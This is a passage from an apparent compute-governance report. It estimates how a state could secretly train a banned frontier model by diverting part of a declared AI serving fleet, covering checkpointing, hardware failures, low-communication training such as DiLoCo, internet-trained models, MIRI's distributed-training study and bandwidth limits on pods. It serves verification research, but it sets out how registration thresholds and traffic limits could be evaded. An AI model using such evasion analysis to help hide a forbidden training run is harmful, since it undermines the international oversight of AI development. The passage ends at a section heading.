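The reference run needs 0.3% of the fleet's total rated speed, which is 1% of its chips at 30% utilisation. If only 3.6% of each chip's rated speed were available for training, the run would need about 8% of the fleet, or 80,000 chips. That estimate is optimistic because it applies a LoRA result to a run that trains every parameter of a new model. Such a run can't share the served model's parameters and needs the full 16 bytes of memory for each parameter of its own. The published systems show that fine-tuning can run beside serving, but they are weak evidence that large-scale training from scratch can, so a state with a choice would probably borrow whole servers.

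Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. In this later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training job uses the scores to adjust the parameters. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary inference. Rollouts took over 70% of the total time in Gao and colleagues' tests, and their system ran them on serving chips without exceeding response-time limits. Companies already do something similar. *PEARL* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers use a rollout service that other work can interrupt, and that the developers of Kimi, another Chinese model, extend rollouts onto idle servers.

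Rollouts suit spare chips because each attempt is independent. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if a server drops out during rollouts, the job loses one attempt, whereas losing a server during the parameter updates can interrupt a whole training step. *Spotlight* (2026) adds that spare cloud chips tend to be scattered over many servers with slow links between them, which greatly hinders updates but has little effect on rollouts. *RLBoost* (2025) therefore puts rollouts on interruptible chips and keeps the updates on reserved ones. A forbidden run made up mostly of reinforcement learning would fit into a serving fleet more easily than the reference run. An agreement would have to specify whether rollouts count towards the training threshold.

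### What an interruption costs

When a training job loses a chip, it may lose all the work since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. After getting replacement chips, the job loads that checkpoint and repeats the work that came after it.

Borrowing a chip for a very short idle period can reduce the amount of training done. *Elastic deep learning in multi-tenant GPU cluster* (2019) found that about 40% of idle periods in one cluster lasted less than four minutes. It gives the example of a job on four chips that could borrow a fifth for four minutes. If the whole job has to pause for 30 seconds to add the chip and another 30 to release it, five chips train for three minutes, which is 900 chip-seconds of work. Without the fifth chip, the job would have done 960 chip-seconds in the same four minutes.

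For longer periods, the operator has to decide how often to save. Frequent checkpoints take time, while rare ones mean more repeated work. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, τ the time between checkpoints, M the average time between interruptions, and R the time needed to restart. An interruption comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of time lost is approximately

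loss = C ÷ τ + τ ÷ (2M) + R ÷ M

The restart term doesn't depend on τ. The other two add up to the least when they are equal, which gives the standard formula for the best interval, known as Young's formula:

τ = √(2 × C × M)

At that interval, saving and repeated work together take up a fraction √(2C ÷ M) of the job's time. If interruptions become four times as frequent, this loss doubles and the loss from restarts quadruples. The approximation holds only when C and R are much shorter than M.

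The next table assumes that saving takes 30 seconds and restarting takes five minutes. The reference case's 30% utilisation applies only while the job is running, so lost time lengthens the run (own arithmetic).

| Average time between interruptions | Best time between checkpoints | Share of time lost | Length of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 38 minutes | 3% | about 400 days |
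| 5 hours | 17 minutes | 7% | about 420 days |
| One hour | 8 minutes | 21% | about 490 days |
| 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 47% | about 740 days |

A training job that gives up its servers once a day loses very little time, but one that must give them up at every burst of user requests spends about half its time saving, restarting and repeating work. A state that wanted the model soon would therefore give the job a stable block of servers, even if this slightly reduced the capacity available to users.

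### Failing, replaced and mismatched chips

Chips also fail for reasons unrelated to users. In the best-known record, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites this figure in its own study of a run on 504 chips. At the same rate per chip, ten thousand chips would have about 4.7 interruptions a day, or one every five hours, and more than 1,800 over 389 days (own arithmetic).

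Newer figures from Meta are somewhat better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is about 2.9 a day for ten thousand chips (own arithmetic). Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory were the largest single cause.

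The job still spent 95–97% of its time training, which implies that it lost five to eight minutes in total to each interruption. If the reference job lost eight minutes 4.7 times a day, it would lose under 3% of its time, or about ten days over the whole run (own arithmetic). A covert team would probably do worse than Meta, whose tools collect data from every chip every few seconds and find the faulty server. Even under the less favourable assumptions in the table above, a job interrupted every five hours would lose only 7% of its time.

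Failures are a much bigger problem for jobs that use more chips. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If all the chips have to stop together, recovery takes up to 10 minutes and leaves 44% of the time for training. Meta raised this to 80% by dividing the job into large groups of chips that can fail and restart without stopping the others.

This largely rules out the most thinly spread version of the slow run, in which a single synchronized job uses 1% of the time of each of a million chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, a chip would fail about every three minutes (own arithmetic), so the job would fail again before it had restarted. It could work only if groups of chips trained separately for long periods, which causes other problems ("How scattered chips train one model").

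The state also needs spare servers while it repairs the broken ones. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that a hardware repair takes three to five days, and considers this perhaps too short for hardware in high demand. If 78% of 4.7 daily interruptions each took an eight-chip server out of use for that long, between 90 and 150 chips would be missing at any time, or up to 1.5% of the job (own arithmetic). However, failure rates are uneven, and varied by a factor of seven in one cluster that the paper cites. IBM's hardware failure rates were also worse, at 2–5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Over thirteen months, failures at that rate would equal 26–65% of the hardware. A serving fleet of a million chips could easily replace them all, so the main burden on the state would be the work and attention this takes rather than the lost capacity.

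A defective chip may return wrong numbers without stopping the job, and the error can spread through the model before anyone notices. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from bad numbers or corrupted data to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the only visible sign was a sudden jump in 32 parameters out of two trillion. Such faults would be harder to trace in a covert project with few engineers, and a long run gives them more time to occur.

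Mixed hardware also wastes capacity. *StickyInvoc* (2026) describes a research cluster with eight main chip models released over eight years, and a fleet that grows quickly will also contain several generations. In tightly synchronized training, every chip waits for the slowest. If half of a job's chips are H100s and half are GB200s rated at 2.53 times the speed, and each gets the same amount of work, the job uses only 57% of its combined rated speed (own arithmetic). An engineer can give the faster chips more work or use only one chip model. In a fleet of a million chips, it should be easy at the start to find ten thousand of the same model. It gets harder if the operator replaces that model during the run, or if the state wants to move the job to newer chips as the fleet grows.

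### A realistic range for utilisation

A well-run job on a dedicated cluster reaches about 40% of rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is roughly what Meta achieved with Llama 3. A slow run gets less than that because of interruptions, uneven hardware and slower links. The utilisation figures in the next table account for these losses, and the job always gets 1% of the reference fleet's chip-time. The durations are this report's own calculations.

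| Utilisation | Conditions | Length of the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Stable block of identical servers with fast links | 333 days |
| 30% | The same, with more failures or somewhat slower links | 389 days |
| 20% | Hourly interruptions, and another third lost to mixed chips and slow links | 584 days |
| 10% | Interruptions every 20 minutes, and half of the rest lost to mixed chips and slow links | 3.2 years |

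A state that borrows whole servers would most plausibly reach 20–30% utilization, so the run would take 389 to 584 days. Reaching 35% would require conditions close to those of a dedicated training cluster. At 10%, the state would have good reason to change its plan, because it could finish the same run in about 195 days by using 2% of the fleet in stable blocks at 30% utilization. The estimated losses in utilization are based on guesses about how the state would run the job, and the loss from the links between servers is the least certain.

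## How scattered chips train one model

How fast the links between servers need to be depends heavily on how soon the state wants to finish the run.

### Why training chips exchange results

A large training job runs many copies of the model in parallel and gives each copy a share of every batch of text. Because the copies process different text, they compute slightly different corrections to the parameters. If each copy applied only its own corrections, the copies would diverge, and the state would end up with dozens of poorly trained models instead of one good one.

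Data-parallel training, the usual method, keeps the copies of the model identical. After every step, each copy sends out its corrections, receives the average over all copies, and applies that average. The result is the same as if one large machine had processed the whole batch.

In the reference case, one copy of the 0.9-trillion-parameter model needs at least 183 chips. With 256 chips per copy, to leave some working memory, ten thousand chips hold 39 copies. If each batch contains 60 million tokens, training on 18 trillion tokens takes about 305,000 steps. Over a 389-day run, each step lasts 110 seconds. At two bytes per correction, each copy sends about 1.8 TB per step and receives the same amount, for a total of 3.7 TB. This requires about 265 Gbit/s per copy, counting both directions, or about 1 Gbit/s per chip (own arithmetic).

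Smaller batches would mean more frequent exchanges. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with batches of about 16 million tokens. With batches of that size, the reference run would take 1.1 million steps and need about 1 Tbit/s per copy. Model size doesn't affect the bandwidth needed if the total FLOP stay the same, because a smaller model exchanges less data at each step but needs proportionally more steps.

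A slower run needs proportionally less bandwidth, because each copy still exchanges 3.7 TB per step but has more time to do it (own arithmetic, for 10^26 FLOP on the reference fleet).

| Diverted fraction | Length of the run | Time per step | Bandwidth per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 days | 1.1 seconds | 26,500 Gbit/s |
| 5% | 78 days | 22 seconds | 1,320 Gbit/s |
| 1% | 389 days | 110 seconds | 265 Gbit/s |
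| 0.1% | 10.7 years | 18 minutes | 26 Gbit/s |

This saving applies only to traffic between copies. Within a copy, each chip holds one part of the model, and the chips pass intermediate results along for every token. If the reference model's layers are 16,384 numbers wide, as in Llama 3.1 405B, each boundary between two groups of layers carries about 7 Gbit/s, however few copies there are (own arithmetic). Mixtures of experts need more because, at every layer, the chips have to send each token to its experts and collect the results. Nvidia therefore recommends keeping this traffic inside a single rack. So even if the copies are far apart, the chips within each copy have to be close together.

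### Merging every hundred steps

In low-communication training, the copies work separately for many steps and merge their results only occasionally. The simplest version, local SGD, comes from a 2019 paper by Stich. Its best-known successor is the method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues of Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). One round goes as follows:

1. All copies start from the same parameters, θ.
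2. Each copy takes H ordinary training steps on its own text without contacting the others. These inner steps leave copy r with its own parameters, θᵣ.
3. Each copy calculates how far it has moved, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. The copies exchange these changes and average them to get Δ.
4. In the outer step, every copy goes back to θ and applies the average change: new θ = θ − α × Δ, where α sets the size of the move.

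With α = 1, the outer step averages the copies' parameters, as local SGD does. DiLoCo adds momentum, so part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over into the next.

Each merge moves as much data as an ordinary exchange but happens H times less often. If the reference run merges every 100 steps, or about every three hours, the average bandwidth each copy needs falls from 265 to about 2.7 Gbit/s (own arithmetic). A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, merges the model one part at a time while training continues, so the chips don't have to wait for the transfer.

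Compression can reduce the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that merged every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values in each change, using two bits for each value plus 12 bits for its position. Each copy added most of the unsent remainder to its next change, so little was permanently lost. The paper reports a 146-fold reduction, which matches a comparison with 32-bit numbers. Against the 16-bit corrections assumed here, the reduction would be about 73-fold (own arithmetic).

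In their system, however, each copy downloads the compressed changes of all the others, so incoming traffic grows with the number of copies. With 39 copies of the reference model, each would upload at about 60 Mbit/s and download at about 2.3 Gbit/s (own arithmetic). That download rate is hardly better than merging every 100 steps without compression.

### What infrequent merging does to the model

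Update staleness is the gap between the model version a chip used to compute a correction and the version that receives it. Ordinary data-parallel training has none. In low-communication training, a copy on the last step of a 100-step round computes its correction without anything the other copies learned in the previous 99 steps. Staleness depends on the number of steps, so spreading a run over a year doesn't make its updates any staler.

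This has worked well for small models in tests. Douillard and colleagues found that training eight copies worked as well as fully synchronous training with 500 times less communication, though Scher and Thiergart point out that the model had only 150 million parameters. They also cite a 2024 test by Jaghouar and colleagues of a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which performed slightly worse than the baseline when the copies merged every 125 steps and worse still when they merged every 500.

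Later results at larger sizes are better. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) fitted scaling laws for DiLoCo and checked them by training models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo gave lower error than data-parallel training on the same number of tokens, with over 100 times less communication. The penalty for infrequent merging seems to shrink as models grow, but the reference model is about ninety times larger than the 10-billion-parameter model, so applying this trend to it is a long extrapolation.

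A second kind of staleness arises when copies don't wait for each other. A copy that falls behind, because of an interruption or slower chips, may deliver its change after the others have merged theirs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system where independent groups of chips train at their own pace and a central synchronizer combines their results. In tests with continuous, deliberately caused hardware failures, the system still produced models comparable to those from data-parallel training, for both ordinary models and mixtures of experts. This design makes the thinly spread job more practical because a failure stops one group rather than the whole run.

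### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models on computers connected only by the internet. The table lists the main documented runs. Its FLOP figures are this report's own calculations, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 times |
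| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 times |

Even the largest, Covenant-72B, used half the computation that the MIRI draft would ban. On average, about 17 participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, contributed to each merge, and at least 70 took part at some point. The chips alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging results, so they were training 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, which merged every 100 steps with much weaker compression, was 82%.

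Lidin and colleagues say that no participant's download speed exceeded 500 Mbit/s, which doesn't fit the 70 seconds. A participant had to download up to nineteen compressed changes per merge, each about 2 GB, and nineteen would take ten minutes at that speed (own arithmetic). The connections were probably several times faster than stated, so the run is weaker evidence for training over ordinary home connections than it appears.

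The finished model is about as good as centrally trained models of its size. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. It did worse than LLaMA-2 on two tests of common-sense reasoning, scoring 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag and 75.9% against 80.4% on WinoGrande. LLaMA-2 had nearly twice as many training tokens, but it dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B finished its training on a curated mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't fully controlled. The other two internet-trained models they tested did much worse. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Psyche Consilience 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four answers.

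*Agora* (2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research, reports that 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B, a much smaller model, in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics chips. Each contributor held only one stage of the model, so the method doesn't require each site to have enough memory for a whole copy.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger model than any of these, with 107 billion parameters, over 1 Gbit/s links in July 2025. The parameter count doesn't show how much training the model received. In March 2026 the company said it was retraining the model publicly and would release the parameters and test scores at the end, which would let outsiders judge the model.

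### MIRI's study of small hidden sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to extrapolate from such runs. This MIRI study tests the institute's own draft agreement, which requires states to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Rahman imagines a well-funded developer who keeps every site just below that limit and connects the sites through consumer internet, at 100 Mbit/s with a 100-millisecond delay. The developer has up to 740 days, which assumes the agreement has slowed progress in hardware and methods.

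Rahman's simulator starts with the operations that the chips actually perform and discounts them for what scattered training wastes:

useful FLOP = FLOP performed × η(merging) × η(compression) × η(copies) × η(pipeline)

The merging factor is 1 − a × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between merges and a falls as models get larger, to about 0.05 at 250 billion parameters. At that size, merging every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the work. The compression factor is 0.99, based on Covenant-72B. The factor for copies is usually the most important, and ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. Each copy learns from different text, so their weights change in different ways, and the average of many copies can be worse than any one of them. The last factor applies only when several sites share one copy and have to compress the intermediate results they send each other.

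Computation also counts for less if the model is too small for the amount of training. A site with 16 H100s has 1,280 GB of chip memory, which limits the size of the model it can train, so a developer with a lot of computing capacity would have to train a small model on far more text than is efficient. The simulator calculates how much well-proportioned training would produce an equally good model. The table gives Rahman's cheapest configuration for each target.

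| Target (useful FLOP) | Sites | Share of the work that is useful | Equivalent well-proportioned training | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 60% | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

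A developer could thus break the MIRI draft's ban with two small sites. Training with 10^26 FLOP is possible but very wasteful, because an efficient developer could train an equally good model with a fifth of the computation. If the run takes the full 740 days, the chips achieve less than 3% of their rated speed, compared with about 40% in the smaller configurations (own arithmetic). They are this slow because each copy of the model has to be split between two sites, so the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for intermediate results to cross a 100 Mbit/s link.

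The results for smaller training runs are more reliable than those for larger ones. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times that size and up to 250 times as many copies. More pessimistic assumptions about compressing intermediate results would halve the quality-adjusted result at 2,000 sites. The simulator also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and that all sites finish each round together. Rahman argues that real delays wouldn't change the main finding, which seems fair given the tests with deliberate failures.

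MIRI changed its draft in response. The original text covered any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s if the chips were in the same place, had more than 25 Gbit/s of combined bandwidth between servers, or worked together over a network. This already covered scattered training in principle, but an inspector who found one small site couldn't easily prove that it belonged to a larger job. The new text also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This closes a gap for older chips with a lot of memory for their speed, since fifty A100s have slightly less capacity than 16 H100s but 4,000 GB of memory.

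With the memory limit, the largest model that fits at one unregistered site falls from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters, and the developer needs about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Rahman estimates that this raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published before the full study, says the cost nearly doubles. Either way, the extra cost would hardly deter a state. The extra sites matter more, because each one needs equipment and technicians, which gives intelligence services and whistleblowers another chance to find the operation.

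### Why a declared fleet is an easier place to train

The registration limits do nothing against the slow run, because the state has already registered its fleet. A site with a hundred thousand declared chips is far above every limit.

Most of the technical obstacles in Rahman's scenario also disappear. The state can give each copy 256 neighbouring chips with 20 TB of memory between them, so it doesn't have to train an undersized model. Nvidia's current GB300 racks provide each chip with 800 Gbit/s for traffic between racks and 1.8 TB/s within a rack. The reference job needs only about 1 Gbit/s per chip between copies, even if it exchanges everything at every step. A fleet with such links could run ordinary data-parallel training and avoid the newer methods and their effect on quality.

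Distance isn't necessarily an obstacle either. The networking company DriveNets (2026) announced a link of 111.2 Tbit/s between two data centres 52 miles apart. If the link performs as announced, it could carry the full exchange for about 420 copies of the reference model at the reference pace, while the job has only 39 (own arithmetic).

Older or cheaper parts of a serving fleet may have much slower links. Low-communication training would help there, with a modest loss of efficiency. If Rahman's merging factor for a 250-billion-parameter model also holds for the reference model, merging every 100 steps would waste 10% of the work and lengthen the run from 389 to 432 days (own arithmetic). The loss from training many copies is harder to estimate. In Rahman's simulator, a run with 34 copies keeps only 37% of the work, but that is for a much smaller model, and the loss shrinks as models get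 larger. The state could also avoid much of this loss by merging more often than a home connection allows.

A verifier can't rule out training just because traffic between servers is light. Seferis and Fist's proposed test for cloud providers uses bandwidth as one of three signs of training, and low-communication methods make that sign in particular less reliable.

### Limiting the bandwidth between servers

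A verifier could instead have the fleet's operator divide its chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and a connection to everything else that is too slow for training. Users would notice little because text needs little bandwidth, but copies of the model being trained in different pods could exchange results only slowly. Rahman rejects bandwidth limits for hidden sites because nobody can restrict millions of home connections. That objection doesn't apply to a declared data centre, where inspectors can examine the cables and switches.

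Scher and Thiergart give an example with pods of 128 H100s. Training Llama 3.1 405B involved exchanging 812 GB in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s. Serving the same model requires at most about 85 KB/s of text per pod, 1.5 million times less. They then assume that a violator merges 100 times less often and compresses each merge 100-fold, which cuts the training figure to 13.1 MB/s. A limit of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) would still leave enough bandwidth to serve text but would slow this training run about 100-fold. They present the limit as an illustration because nobody has shown that the two savings can be combined at this scale.

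The slow run is harder to stop this way. With the same savings, the reference job needs only about 13 Mbit/s in each direction, so a 1 Mbit/s limit slows it 13-fold, from 389 days to about 14 years (own arithmetic). That would still be enough to stop it. Diverting more of the fleet would not help, because every additional copy faces the same limit and larger batches bring only limited gains. The limit would thus cap training at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a year for a model that fits in one pod. Larger models would be slowed more, since their intermediate results would also have to cross the slow links.

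A bandwidth limit can't stop a job that fits within one pod. At 30% utilisation, 128 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 305 days without sending anything to another pod (own arithmetic). Such limits therefore suit an agreement with a high threshold better than one with a low one.

The hardware has also changed since Scher and Thiergart made their estimate in 2024. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, estimates that a pod of 72 current Nvidia chips could take in 5 to 6 MB/s of text, including overhead. That is more than 40 times the 1 Mbit/s limit, and images would need 30 to 60 MB/s. The company therefore recommends a limit of 1 Gbit/s per pod, which is 1,000 times higher.

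Lucid Computing claims that this would still make training at least 350 times slower, but its estimate is for a model with 60 trillion parameters, one copy of which would fill dozens of pods. The design also sends requests to pods at random so that they can't easily pass intermediate results to each other. The reference model is far smaller. Its training state takes about 15 TB by the usual method, or about half that by the leaner method the company assumes, and a pod has 13.5 TB of its fastest memory, so a copy would roughly fit in one pod. Merging every 100 steps takes about 1.3 Gbit/s each way without compression, so a 1 Gbit/s limit would barely slow the run (own arithmetic). The company says its design doesn't cover models that fit in one pod. Nobody has tested the design yet, and an AI research tool generated the appendix with the slowdown estimates.

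These two proposals leave a verifier in a difficult position, because a traffic limit strict enough to stop the slow run would also throttle text services on current hardware, and a limit loose enough for image services would also allow the run. The gap between serving and training traffic is enormous for a fast run, but it may disappear for a run that takes a year and compresses its merges.

Both proposals would also burden lawful services. At 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly opening a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise each opening. Services that generate images, audio or video might need exemptions with extra oversight. Under Lucid Computing's design, web searches and code execution would have to move outside the pods, and random routing would force a pod to reprocess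 the whole conversation with each new message. Inspectors would also have to make sure pods contained no hidden wireless equipment, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Limits are also easy to reverse. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that an operator openly leaving the agreement could replace the slow equipment. The limits are mainly useful against a state that wants to stay in the agreement while breaking it.

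Reinforcement learning weakens bandwidth limits further. Most of its computation can go into rollouts, which produce ordinary text, so a limit that allows text also allows rollouts. The limit would still slow updating the parameters and sending new versions to the chips that generate rollouts, but those steps can be a small part of the total work. Scher and Thiergart raise the same concern about training that relies heavily on text generated by other models. As developers shift more computation from processing existing text to generating new text, a bandwidth limit will restrict a shrinking share of the work of building a better model.

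## What the delay and the chips cost

A state whose chips are well enough connected still has to wait more than a year for the reference model. Meanwhile, the secret model loses value through obsolescence, as other researchers find better training methods, manufacturers sell faster chips, and rivals may release better models. For the reference run, this loss matters more than the financial cost, but how much value the model loses depends heavily on whether the agreement also slows AI research.

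### Why a very long run loses to one that starts later

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out when a developer with a fixed budget and deadline should buy chips and start training. Starting later leaves less time to train but buys better chips for the same money.

Let H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt) be the FLOP per year that one dollar of new hardware performs if the developer buys it at time t, where g is the rate of improvement. A developer who buys at time S and trains until the deadline T gets

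FLOP per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

Now suppose the developer waits slightly longer, by a small part of a year d. The chips are better by a share g × d, and the training time shrinks by a share d ÷ (T − S). Waiting pays as long as the gain is bigger than the loss, which is true whenever the remaining time is longer than 1/g. The best run therefore lasts

T − S = 1 ÷ g

and any longer run would have achieved more by starting later. The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so hardware that improves 1.35 times a year has g = ln 1.35 = 0.30.

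Better training methods strengthen the case for waiting because each operation achieves more. The rates of improvement in hardware and methods add together. In 2022, hardware improvement alone gave a limit of 3.6 years. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that methods had improved 44-fold over seven years, and including that improvement lowered the limit to 1.2 years.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation in 2025 with newer estimates, in which methods improve by a factor of 3 a year (between 2 and 6) and hardware by a factor of 1.35. The limit is then 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

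In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case closer to a growing serving fleet, in which the developer keeps adding new chips during the run but can't change the training method after the start. The best run length is then 10.2 months, but this result still uses the growth rates from 2022. With the 2025 rates for methods and hardware, the same equation gives about 6.6 months (own arithmetic).

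### The reference run is only slightly too long

The reference run takes 12.8 months, longer than all of these recent estimates but inside Epoch AI's interval. The 8.6-month limit is also somewhat too strict here. A state that uses a fleet of constant size gets no better chips by waiting, so only progress in methods counts toward the limit. If methods improve threefold a year, the limit becomes 1 ÷ ln 3 = 0.91 years, or 332 days (own arithmetic).

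The same rule holds for a state that has no deadline but wants a certain capability as early as possible. Waiting s years cuts the FLOP needed for the same result by a factor of 3^s. The reference run would finish in 389 days if the state started it today, and in about 385 if the state waited 52 days and then trained for 332. So the reference run is too long by the rule, but correcting this would save less than a week.

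The rule matters more for much longer runs. The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 5.3 years on 1% of the fleet. A state that waited 1.6 years before starting would have an equally good model after 2.5 years, including the wait (own arithmetic). Starting such a run now would be foolish, at least while methods improve this fast and the state can learn about them.

### How much of the work goes out of date

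Training methods improve 3.2-fold between the first day and day 389. If the state fixes its recipe on the first day, anyone using the newest methods on day 389 could train an equally good model with about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the run's 10^26 FLOP. The size of this loss depends heavily on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ by far more than a factor of two.

The common estimate that the computation needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year comes from an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the analysis found a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Scher and Thiergart illustrate the pace with a model that needs 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety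 Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

Anson Ho gives a higher estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year once the later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he admits that his guess might change from one day to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach each level of capability. By that measure, the computation needed halves every two months.

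Lower estimates include fewer kinds of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the core learning algorithm has improved only about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the Transformer (the design behind current language models) and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data. It attributes much of the remaining improvement to better data and tuning for particular hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same.

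The table applies these rates to the reference run. The last column assumes that the fleet doesn't grow (own arithmetic).

| Progress in methods per year | Basis | FLOP needed on day 389 for an equal model | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Core algorithm only | 7.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 years |
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, fixed data and size | 6.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 4.8 × 10^25 | 17 months |
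| 3 times | Epoch AI's central estimate | 3.1 × 10^25 | 11 months |
| 6 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7 months |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 8.6 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, catching up | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3 months |

Threefold progress a year seems a reasonable middle estimate here, though the evidence for any particular number is poor. The lowest estimates leave out better data, which rivals would certainly use. The highest rest on few models, and so few data points can give absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tries a similar method, warns that a careless reading of its data would show progress of 5^12 times a year, or about 240 million. Part of the fast catching-up probably also comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which somebody must train first.

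A frozen recipe is the worst case, because engineers can change a good deal in the middle of a run. They can switch to better data, adjust how large a step the parameters take, and use the newest techniques for the final stages. They can't easily replace the basic design of the model without starting again. If the state could adopt every improvement on the day it appeared, its work would be worth

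(1 − e^(−gT)) ÷ (gT)

of the same FLOP done entirely with the newest methods. At 3 times a year, this is 59%, compared with 31% for a frozen recipe (own arithmetic). The early months would still have used old methods, so the state can't get all of it back. Ho thinks that most of the recent progress may come from data, which is one of the easier things to change, so a competent team would probably end up nearer 59% than 31%.

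### Where the calculation doesn't fit a secret run

Sevilla and colleagues had in mind a developer who is short of money and can always buy a shorter run later, with better chips. A state under an agreement may have plenty of money and still be unable to buy a faster run, because the diverted fraction depends on what inspectors would miss. Its only alternative to a slow run might be no run at all, in which case the greater efficiency of a later run gives it little reason to wait.

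The model also describes developers' behavior poorly. In 2023 a mentorship project involving Epoch AI's own researchers tested it on data from 95 past training runs. The longest had taken six months, which was within all of the model's limits except the shortest. But developers didn't seem to be making the trade-off the model describes. Their chips were on average about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computation they got per dollar, and longer runs consistently got more computation per dollar than shorter ones. Developers who answered questions said they rarely delayed training to wait for better hardware. The project concluded with high confidence that the model was wrong about how developers choose, but that its upper limits remained plausible.

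Jaime Sevilla later replied that he still thought the argument made sense as an upper limit. He agreed that developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. He expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and methods kept improving at their recent pace.

This exchange should make a verifier less confident that secret runs will be short. A state that keeps its model secret loses no customers by finishing late, so it lacks the main commercial reason for short runs. Commercial runs are also getting longer. In its 2025 update, Epoch AI found that frontier training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach nine months around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A thirteen-month run would be unusual but conceivable.

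### An agreement that slows research makes slow runs worthwhile

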